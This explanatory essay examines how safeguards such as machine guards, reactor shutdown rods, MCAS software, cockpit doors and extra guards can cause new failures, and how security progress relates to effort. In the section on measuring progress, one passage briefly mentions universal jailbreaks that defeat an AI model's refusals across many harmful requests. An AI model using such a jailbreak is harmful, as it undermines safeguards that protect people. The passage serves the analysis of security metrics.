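# Do safeguards create new failures, and how does security improve with effort?

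## What counts as a safeguard causing a failure, and how is security progress measured?

A safeguard is anything people add to a system to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a smoke alarm, a software patch, a filter on an AI model's output, a training method, a procedure or a test. It becomes part of the system, so it can break, and an adversary can attack it. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can fail, and a system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can act on it. A safeguard normally removes some failure modes and some of the attack surface, but it can also add to both.

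Regulators and standards bodies have written rules to address the possibility that safeguards create new hazards. The US federal rule on machine guards requires that a guard "does not offer an accident hazard in itself" (eCFR, *General requirements for all machines*). The current third edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, has a separate clause on "Risks arising from risk control measures" (ISO, 2019). Manufacturers must check that each protective measure introduces no new risk and leaves the other risks unaffected (BSI, *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*). For computers, *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems* (Wolff, 2016) argues that defences can create "new, unforeseen vulnerabilities" in the systems they are meant to protect, and that the belief that "more is better" ignores how the components of a complex system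 interact.

How often safeguards cause failures, and how much harm those failures do compared with the harm the safeguards prevent, depends partly on the facts and partly on what one counts. The same is true of whether security keeps improving in proportion to the money and labour people spend on it.

### Four cases that look alike

People say that a safeguard "failed" in at least four situations. One test that helps tell them apart is whether the same person would still have been harmed if the same events had happened without the safeguard.

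A smoke alarm with a dead battery does not start a fire, but it leaves a sleeping family in about the same danger as having no alarm. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a National Fire Protection Association report, found that in home fires large enough to trigger an alarm, hardwired alarms operated 94% of the time and battery-powered alarms 81%. Power source problems, such as missing or dead batteries, were the most common reason alarms failed to operate.

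A safeguard can also work and leave part of the hole open. The recall of air bags made by the company Takata is an example. Mueller, in *Airbags*, a guide from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, puts the recall at an estimated 67 million vehicles by 2022, of which 6 million still had the old air bags. The people in those cars, roughly one in eleven, face the danger they would have faced had nobody ordered a recall. (The faulty air bag is a safeguard too, and a harmful one: Mueller gives 23 confirmed US deaths from the defect. The recall is a second safeguard on top of it.)

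Burglar bars on a window can create a failure that could not have happened without them. The Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office (2018) counted 12 residents who died between 2012 and 2016 in home fires where security bars contributed to the death, ten of them in a single fire in Memphis. Without the bars, residents could have used the window to escape and firefighters could have used it to enter. The office recommends a quick-release device that opens the bars from the inside without a key, which keeps the protection against burglars and removes most of the risk of being trapped.

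Finally, a safeguard can move the attacker or the risk elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. When US banks put chips into payment cards, the cards became harder to counterfeit. In *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Cordray (2016) expected fraud with stolen card data to shift from shops to remote channels such as online purchases, as it had in other developed countries. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that fraud with counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016. Over the same year, according to American Banker's *Noncash payments fraud is on the rise*, the rate of in-person card fraud fell notably, the rate of remote card fraud rose significantly, and the overall rate hardly changed. This is what one would expect if criminals had changed their method, but one year of data cannot prove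 that the same criminals did so.

Only the window bars and the chip cards caused a new failure, meaning harm to somebody who would otherwise have escaped it. The dead alarm and the unfinished recall failed to protect people. Such failures matter a great deal and may well lead to more deaths, but they are a reason to maintain and finish safeguards, while a new failure may be a reason to redesign a safeguard or leave it out.

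The distinction between causing a failure and failing to prevent one is less clear when people rely on the safeguard. Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) reported a US government survey in which 16% of households believed all their alarms would work but had at least one faulty alarm. If such a household takes less care because it trusts the alarm, the faulty alarm has made matters worse. This is hard to establish in any given case because it depends on what the household would have done otherwise.

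Chua, Parkin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*, drew up a finer list for computer security, working from cases such as phishing, romance fraud and abuse by a partner. Besides displacement, it has six categories:

- insecure norms, where a protection encourages careless habits;
- additional costs, where it loads time or expense onto somebody;
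- misuse, as when people file malicious reports through a system for reporting abuse;
- misclassification, where a filter shuts out legitimate users;
- amplification, where the measure provokes more of the behaviour it was to stop;
- disruption of another safeguard, as when a victim of stalking throws away a compromised phone and with it the evidence for a prosecution.

Chua and colleagues also distinguish measures that introduce a new class of risk, measures that worsen the risk they were meant to manage, and measures that only mask it. The household that wrongly trusts its smoke alarms has a masked risk.

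The evidence does not support treating displacement as inevitable, though sceptics of crime prevention raise it more readily than any of the others. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, examined evaluations of projects that make particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the instances where evaluators looked for it, while crime also fell beyond the project's target in 27%. Where crime did move, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. It is less clear how far this applies to computer crime, because a thief who already holds stolen card numbers can probably switch from shops to websites more easily than a burglar can switch towns.

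### Net effect

A safeguard that causes accidents may still be well worth having. That depends on its net effect, which is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes.

Suppose the presses in a factory crush the hands of 20 workers a year. The owner fits guards that prevent 15 of these injuries, but the guards' own moving edges injure 2 workers who would otherwise have been safe. The yearly total falls from 20 to 7, a net reduction of 13. An inspector who reads only that year's accident reports will find 7 injuries, including the 2 caused by guards, but no record of the 15 that the guards prevented.

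Now the owner fits the same guards to slower presses in a second factory, where only 2 workers a year were injured before. If the guards again prevent three injuries in four, they prevent 1.5 a year but still cause 2, so the factory has 0.5 more injuries a year than it had without them. Deciding whether to keep a safeguard therefore requires knowing how large the original danger was, as well as how many accidents the safeguard causes.

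NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), from the US road-safety regulator, lists 296 confirmed deaths from frontal air bags up to 1 January 2009 and an estimated 28,244 lives saved by the same date. That is about 95 people saved for each one killed, and a net saving of about 27,950 lives. Investigators confirmed the deaths case by case, but the lives saved can only be estimated because nobody can identify which people would have died without an air bag.

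Children accounted for 191 of the 296 deaths. A separate technical report by NHTSA states that the first generation of air bags saved thousands of drivers and adult or teenage passengers but harmed people who were close to the bag when it went off, "especially infants and children". A safeguard can have a large net benefit for a population and still harm a group within it, so Chua and colleagues add a question to their list about which groups are most at risk. They accept that a risk assessment may rationally tolerate some harm from a countermeasure in return for its benefit. They worry about harm that nobody foresaw, because it is left out of the assessment.

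A safeguard's net benefit should also account for the harm it displaces. A bank that counts only counterfeit card fraud will see a benefit of $400 million in the chip figures above. Whether the payment system as a whole gained depends on what happened to remote fraud, and much of that loss may fall on someone other than the bank.

### Three measures of progress

Whether security improves with effort depends on how improvement is measured. Three measures are common, and they can move in different directions at the same time.

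One measure of security progress is the number of flaws found. In software, this often means the number of entries, called CVEs, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This number is hard to interpret. If it doubles in a year, the software may have become worse, twice as many people may have been looking, or the same people may have had better tools. It also doesn't measure how many flaws were repaired.

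Another measure of security progress is how much time, money, computing power or skill a successful attack requires. If breaking into a system took one day last year and takes ten days now, security has improved, even if every determined attacker still gets in. This should be measured for the easiest route still open to the attacker. Chips made payment cards harder to counterfeit but didn't make it harder to type a stolen card number into a website, so for a thief who could do either, the difficulty of fraud rose less than the difficulty of counterfeiting. This measure doesn't apply to hazards without an adversary, such as house fires.

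The remaining measure is harm suffered, in deaths, injuries or money lost. This is what people ultimately care about, but it needs correcting for exposure. The number of fraudulent US card payments rose 12% from 2015 to 2016, from 63.5 million to 71.4 million. But Americans were also making more card payments, and the Federal Reserve found that fraud per 10,000 payments rose only from 4.3 to 4.6 for debit cards and stayed at 11.7 for credit cards. NHTSA similarly divides the number of children killed by passenger air bags by the number of years that vehicles with those air bags spent on the road. The result is 0.539 deaths per million vehicle-years for model year 1995 and 0.065 for model year 1998. Even the corrected figure doesn't show whether deaths fell because air bags became gentler or because parents changed where they seated their children. And where the harm is rare and very large,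 several years without harm may reflect luck or a lack of interest among attackers.

### Growth, ceilings and effort

Given a measure of security and a record of effort, the relation between them can take several shapes. Progress is linear if result = c × effort, where c is a constant, so doubling the effort doubles the result. It is sublinear if doubling the effort yields less than double the result, usually written as result = c × effort^a, with a between 0 and 1. Logarithmic progress is slower still in the long run, since each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the result. Progress is exponential if each added unit of effort multiplies the result by a fixed factor. The standard example is the length of a cryptographic key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

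The table starts each kind of growth at a result of 10 for one unit of effort.

| Effort | Linear: 10 × effort | Sublinear: 10 × effort^0.5 | Logarithmic: 10, plus 4 per doubling | Exponential: doubles with each added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 18 | 80 |
| 8 | 80 | 28 | 22 | 1,280 |
| 16 | 160 | 40 | 26 | 327,680 |

Doubling the result takes four times the effort when a = 0.5 and about ten times when a = 0.3. After the first doubling in the table, the sublinear and logarithmic results are practically the same, as are the linear and exponential ones, so a short run of data will often fit more than one formula. With two observations, the estimate of the exponent a is the logarithm of the ratio of results divided by the logarithm of the ratio of efforts. If four times the effort gave twice the result, a = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

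The choice of measure can determine whether security progress appears to slow down or to grow exponentially. Many security results are reported as a score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of attacks that a defence stops. Suppose a filter on an AI model blocks 90% of attempts to obtain dangerous instructions. A year's work raises this to 99%, and a second year's work, at the same expense, raises it to 99.9%. The score rose by 9 points and then by 0.9, which looks like a steep decline in returns. But an attacker who keeps trying at random needed 10 attempts on average to succeed at the start, 100 after the first year and 1,000 after the second, which is exponential progress. Both descriptions are correct, but a score that cannot pass 100% must flatten as it gets close, whatever the defenders achieve, while the number of attempts an attacker needs has no upper limit. Measures of harm also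 flatten as they improve, because harm cannot fall below zero.

Attacker effort is not always the more flattering measure, and some flat scores reflect a real lack of progress. A score that stalls at 60%, for example, has not reached its ceiling. The calculation above also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker with a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's refusals across a range of harmful requests, may need one attempt where the average suggests a thousand.

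None of this gives a rate of return unless someone has also measured effort, and often nobody has. Suppose the time needed to break a system rises from 10 hours to 40 over three years. If the defenders' total effort also grew fourfold, progress was linear. If it grew sixteenfold, a is 0.5 and returns diminished sharply. If it only doubled, each unit of effort achieved more than the one before. The results are the same in all three cases, and plotting them by year doesn't show which case applies, because budgets and staff change from year to year. Effort is also hard to define, since salaries, hours and computing time may grow at different rates, and defenders benefit from tools that others paid for.

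The chip cards show how easily adoption can be mistaken for effort when calculating how much security improves with effort. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of in-person card spending that went through a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%, about eightfold, while losses from counterfeit cards fell by 13%. The chip share measures how widely the safeguard was used, not how much was spent on it. Calculating the protection gained per dollar would also require the cost of the new cards and terminals.

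## How have safety devices caused accidents?

In several accidents, a safeguard wrecked a machine or killed the people it was meant to protect. Two reactor accidents and three airliner crashes are among the best documented. The fault was sometimes in the safeguard's design, sometimes in its connection to the rest of the system, and in one case arguably in the basic idea behind it.

### Loose plates at Fermi 1

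Fermi 1 was a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. The sodium entered a chamber at the bottom of the reactor vessel, met a steel cone and turned upward through the fuel. The designers worried that if the flow stopped, the fuel would melt, drop onto the steel and collect in a lump large enough to restart the chain reaction. They therefore covered the cone with six thin triangular plates of zirconium, which has a higher melting point than steel, so that molten fuel would spread out and cool. Touran (2022) dates the plates to 1959, several years before the reactor first ran.

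The builders fastened the plates with screws, and two plates came off. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013), an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the usual theory that the pressure of the flowing sodium tore them away. The sodium then carried them up against the underside of the core, where they covered some of the holes it flowed through to reach the fuel.

The plant's staff had months of warning. In June 1966 the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20 to 25% hotter than that leaving the others, and by August it was 40 to 47% hotter, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016). The staff suspected faulty thermometers. They moved four assemblies to see whether the heat moved with them, and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, with the reactor at a fraction of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down.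 Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of another had melted.

The plant's engineers took more than two years to work out what had happened. They pulled out one battered plate in March 1968 and at first blamed it for the blockage. Later that year they drained the sodium, looked inside with a borescope (a viewing tube) and found that a second plate was missing. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1969) describes the second plate as bent and flattened, with a broad surface that made it the more likely cause. The screws were still in the cone where both plates had been.

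The engineers then melted the screw heads on the four remaining plates by remote control and prised the plates off. They also put guards on the fuel inlets in the high-pressure part of the core to keep debris from sealing them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), written for the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the guards a safety improvement and cleared the reactor to restart. The plant also had a new monitor to detect damaged fuel and an analyser to detect malfunctions.

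Nobody put the plates back. According to Lochbaum, the plant's owners had concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow could not happen. If the owners were right, the plates did damage and had no benefit, however well the builders had attached them.

The EPR, a modern European reactor, still has a core catcher to hold molten fuel, but it lies outside the reactor vessel, where a loose piece cannot block the coolant. The fault at Fermi was mainly in the design, which put a thin plate held by screws upstream of the fuel. A reviewer could have foreseen the accident by asking where a plate would go if it came off, although the sociologist Charles Perrow used Fermi as an example in his theory that complex systems produce accidents nobody can foresee.

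### Chernobyl's shutdown rods

The Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine had an emergency button that sent neutron-absorbing rods down into the reactor core to stop the chain reaction quickly. Engineers call this kind of shutdown a scram. When the operators of Unit 4 pressed the button on 26 April 1986, the rods probably made the reaction stronger for a few critical seconds.

The shape of the rods explains this. Below each absorber hung a length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. In normal operation, the graphite kept water out of the space left by a raised absorber, so moving the rod had a larger effect. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began its 18-second descent to full insertion, the graphite displaced the water below it. Reactivity, the tendency of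 the chain reaction to grow, therefore rose in the bottom of the core while the absorber was only just entering at the top.

A safety test had put the core in a state that made this much more dangerous. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. For the test they ran the reactor at low power, where xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel. The operators pulled out most of the rods to compensate. With so few rods in the core, extra steam made the reaction much stronger. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it was driving slowed too, which produced more steam.

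The operators pressed the button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later the power had passed 530 megawatts and was still rising, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the heavy plate attached to them, jamming the rods about halfway down.

Soviet officials first blamed the Chernobyl accident on operators breaking the rules. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised that account and judged that the scram, or emergency shutdown, "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". The advisers added that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could also have started almost the same accident. Their 1986 report had criticised the operators for blocking an automatic shutdown that it claimed would have saved the reactor. The advisers withdrew that criticism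 because the automatic shutdown would have inserted the same rods into the same core.

Soviet engineers had found the problem three years earlier, in 1983, at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but he made none, and the plants never adopted the limits he recommended on pulling rods all the way out. The IAEA report attributes this to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. After the accident, engineers redesigned the rods and cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They also added fixed absorbers and enriched the fuel further, both of which reduced the effect of steam on the reaction.

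Emergency shutdown is a sound idea, and nobody concluded from Chernobyl that reactors should do without it. The rods were badly designed, and the people responsible then had three years to fix or work around the defect, so the accident was a failure of management as much as of engineering.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose pitched up steeply, the engine housings added lift, and the pilot's control column became easier to pull back than the certification rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle.

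The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its final report (2019) that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor while overhauling it. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept bringing it back up, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

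A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. But this procedure was not dependable. On 10 March 2019, another sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its pilots also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

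Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It made small movements of the tail, and a second type of sensor had to confirm the condition. They later extended it to low speeds, allowed it to move the tail about four times as far, and dropped the second check. In their hazard analysis, they assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds, so they did not rate the failure as severe enough to require a backup sensor. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

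The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. It kept MCAS but required fixes to how the system used its sensors, moved the tail and involved the crew. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once each time the angle becomes too steep, instead of repeatedly, and pilots can always overcome its movement of the tail by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator for MCAS failures.

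### The people left to take over

Boeing relied on the pilots as a second safeguard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that job is often hard for people to do well. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operators the tasks that can't yet be automated, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

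Watching is hard because people cannot pay close attention for long to something that almost never changes. Taking over is even harder because operators lose skills they don't use. Someone who has supervised a reliable machine for years may be a beginner again when they have to take control, which tends to happen when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of operators could cope because they had learned to run the process by hand, which their successors might never have done.

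Operators of a more reliable automatic system may need more training, because they get less practice in ordinary work. Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that would be too dangerous. Both cost money, and companies often automate partly to save on labour.

The Chernobyl operators faced a related problem, though automation had not eroded their skills. At low power they had to control the reactor without the detectors inside the core, a task that could require up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. The IAEA report describes them as relying mainly on experience and intuition, but they had little or no experience of a core in that condition. The computer that calculated how much control the rods still gave them was about 50 metres from their console and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

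### The locked door on Germanwings 9525

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that an attacker could not force open or shoot through. The cabin crew still needed to be able to open the door if the pilots fell ill. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside could type an emergency code, and the door would unlock after a short delay unless a pilot moved a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for several minutes. The switch let pilots keep out a hijacker who had forced a flight attendant to reveal the code.

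On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit during the cruise. His co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. During the descent, which took about ten minutes, the cockpit recorder picked up the door buzzer, calls over the intercom and then violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

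The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report (2016) that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately and that the strength of the door had made it impossible to reach him in time. He had severe depression, and a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but neither he nor his doctors told the airline.

The cockpit door worked as the regulators had asked, keeping out the person outside. Of the four safeguards, it comes closest to being flawed in concept, because its designers assumed that the danger would always be outside the cockpit. That assumption is difficult to drop, because if the captain can open the door against the wishes of the person inside, so can a hijacker who is holding the captain.

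The BEA therefore recommended no change to the lock and focused on pilots' health: closer follow-up of those with a psychiatric history, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and support for pilots who hide an illness because they fear losing their income. European regulators also advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. A year later the regulators let airlines decide, and the German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. The German pilots' union had argued that the rule created new risks.

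The net effect of the cockpit doors is hard to calculate because nobody can count the hijackers they deterred. If the doors have prevented even one attack on the scale of September 2001, they have saved far more lives than the 150 lost on flight 9525. But passenger screening and passengers' readiness to fight back also changed after 2001, so no one can say how much of any reduction in attacks is due to the doors.

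### The falling risk of flying

Both aviation cases come from an industry that has added safeguards for decades, including ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance systems and compulsory simulator training. If new safeguards usually did more harm than good, flying should have become more dangerous. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reyes Villa, calculates the worldwide risk that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die on it.

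| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, roughly halving every ten years. It kept falling in the last period even though that period includes both 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. These figures are world averages, and passengers in some poorer countries still face many times the risk of those in the safest ones. Barnett and Reyes Villa used periods longer than a year because single years vary a great deal. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 72 deaths on board in 2023 and 244 in 2024.

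These figures are good evidence that an industry can keep adding safeguards, have accidents because of some of them, and still become much safer. They do not show which safeguards made it safer. Engines became more reliable and weather forecasts improved over the same decades, and both changes would have reduced deaths without any new safeguards.

The figures also don't measure how much risk fell for a given amount of effort. The table lists risk by period, but nobody has a matching total for what manufacturers, airlines and regulators spent on safety in each one.

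## When does another layer of protection add risk?

Engineers usually protect a dangerous process with more than one safeguard in case one fails, a practice known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2026) illustrate the benefit with arithmetic in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single protection that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of harm. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, provided that they fail independently and that harm occurs only if all ten fail.

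If anything that defeats one of the ten layers also defeats the other nine, the chance of harm is 0.1. That is the same as with one layer alone, and ten times the chance with the single good protection.

### Shared causes and failures that spread

Real protections usually fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Suppose two layers each fail with probability 0.01. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A flood then disables both layers with probability 0.001, and each layer has a 0.009 chance of failing for separate reasons. The chance of losing both is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.0011, which is eleven times the figure for independent layers.

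A third layer exposed to the same flood lowers the chance of total failure by only about 7%, whereas a third independent layer would have lowered it by 99%. Moving equipment so that only a twentieth of failures have a shared cause would cut the chance by 45% without adding a layer. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* shows designers how many copies of a component are worth having as shared causes become more common.

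In these examples an extra layer is useless at worst. A layer can add risk only if it can do damage itself. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures with a common external cause, such as the flood, from cascading failures, in which one part breaks another. In July 1989, for example, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two remaining engines had enough thrust to keep the aircraft flying, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, which the industry had considered impossible, and the crew lost normal control.

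The political scientist Scott Sagan used jet engines to show how an extra component can make a system less safe. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) responded to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. In an extract reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for example by starting a fire. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the aircraft could fly on one, the chance of a crash would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. The second engine lowers the risk, but the third raises it because the added chance of a destructive failure is greater than the reduction in the chance of losing all power.

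By the same formula, a third engine helps only if the share of failures that spread is roughly smaller than the chance of an engine failing. If an engine fails once in 1,000 flights, the third engine helps only if fewer than about one failure in 1,000 spreads. So the more reliable the parts already are, the harder it is to justify another copy. According to Sagan, Boeing made a similar calculation before giving its 777 two engines rather than three or more.

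Software engineers face the same trade-off. Brooker (2019) warns that backup components should not add more risk than they remove, and that designers easily underestimate the risk from added complexity. A backup must also be able to carry the full load. A standby database may be too slow to do so when it takes over, because it starts without the recently used data that the main database kept in memory.

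### Are some accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who used Fermi 1 as an example, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, however rare they are. Safeguards add parts and connections, so they can cause new accidents of this kind.

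Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which seemed to contradict him because mistakes there could kill many people but seldom did. They credited habits such as constant training, checking each other's work, studying near misses and letting junior staff halt an operation. Redundancy was central to their explanation, since a second person often caught the first person's error.

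The dispute is hard to settle because disasters are rare. A plant that has run for 30 years without one could still have a yearly risk of nearly 10%. Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider the high-reliability findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

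Perrow's theory is more convincing as a warning about where to look for accidents than as a forecast of how many there will be, since it gives no accident rate. Perrow counted aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet flying became much safer while the industry kept adding safeguards.

### When more guards mean less security

Sagan applied these ideas to people. A guard who secretly works for the attackers is like an engine that catches fire, because a single one can defeat all the others. Hiring more guards makes it more likely that at least one is an insider.

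Adding guards can add risk because a guard may be the attacker. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recount that officials sent extra security staff to Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's residence in 1984 after death threats. The officials prepared for an attack from outside, but that October two of her own guards killed her, one of long standing and the other newly added. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Guards are therefore a serious part of the insider problem, but this figure doesn't show whether they do more harm than good, because the database cannot include thefts they deterred.

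As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack from outside is 0.1 with no guards and halves with each guard, so it is 0.1 × 0.5^n with n guards. Each guard also adds a 0.002 chance of an equally harmful attack from inside.

| Guards | Outside risk | Insider risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0020 | 0.0520 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0060 | 0.0185 |
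| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0143 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0100 | 0.0131 |
| 6 | 0.0016 | 0.0120 | 0.0136 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0200 | 0.0201 |

Total risk is lowest with five guards. The fifth removes slightly more risk than he adds, and a sixth would add slightly more than he removes. Ten guards are still far better than none, and the risk doesn't return to its unguarded level until there are 50. The best number would rise to six if better vetting halved the insider risk, and fall to two if the outside risk were a tenth as large.

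Sagan's next concern was that people do less when they know others are keeping watch too. This can affect backup guards but not backup machines, because guards know about each other. Something close to this happened before a US Army major, Nidal Hasan, shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew of his emails to a suspected terrorist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each office thought the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was.

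Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other but questioned how strongly. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness. The force peaks at about 84% effectiveness with two guards and is worthless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. If the reduction is only 5%, the force soon approaches 100% and stays there for a long time. There was no public data to show which assumption was right.

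Bunn also gave reasons why guards might become more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at US nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. A larger force might stay and fight. It could also require two people to be present for any critical task, which a very small force may be unable to do, and one traitor among 20 matters less than one among five. But Bunn added three drawbacks of expanding in a hurry: tired guards working overtime, weaker background checks and pressure to hold down pay. He suggested testing whether more guards help through the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already ran, in which both sides carried harmless weapons like those in laser tag.

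A single attack can defeat a two-person rule if it coerces both people. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together. In 2004, thieves kidnapped both managers' families to force their cooperation, and took £26 million.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation of a site that kept hiring guards until it felt secure. With insiders in the model, security rose at first and then fell, because the number of guards outgrew the managers' ability to supervise them. With neglect of duty alone, the site still reached its security target but needed more guards. Neglect also made the insider problem worse. When supervision grew along with the force, security no longer collapsed. These results depend on his assumptions, including that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, but they suggest that an organisation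 which adds guards should spend part of the money on supervising them.

### Do people use up the safety they gain?

Sagan's remaining argument was that people who feel safer take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s, US regulators required seat belts, padded dashboards and other protections in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman used the trend from earlier years to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the actual totals were no lower. His year-by-year figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents. He inferred that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully.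 Economists now call this the Peltzman effect, and psychologists call it risk compensation.

Peltzman's result depends heavily on his prediction of what would have happened without the rules, and later research has mostly found a smaller effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat-belt use and deaths across US states. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and saw no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. But drivers can offset much of a safeguard's benefit by driving less carefully. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as drivers without them, and braked hard more often.

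James Hedlund's 2000 review of the research helps explain the difference. People are more likely to compensate when they notice a safeguard, when it affects how they feel or what they can do, when they have something to gain from taking more risk, and when they are free to change their behaviour. Anti-lock brakes meet these conditions better than a padded dashboard, because a driver can feel the brakes working and use them to drive faster.

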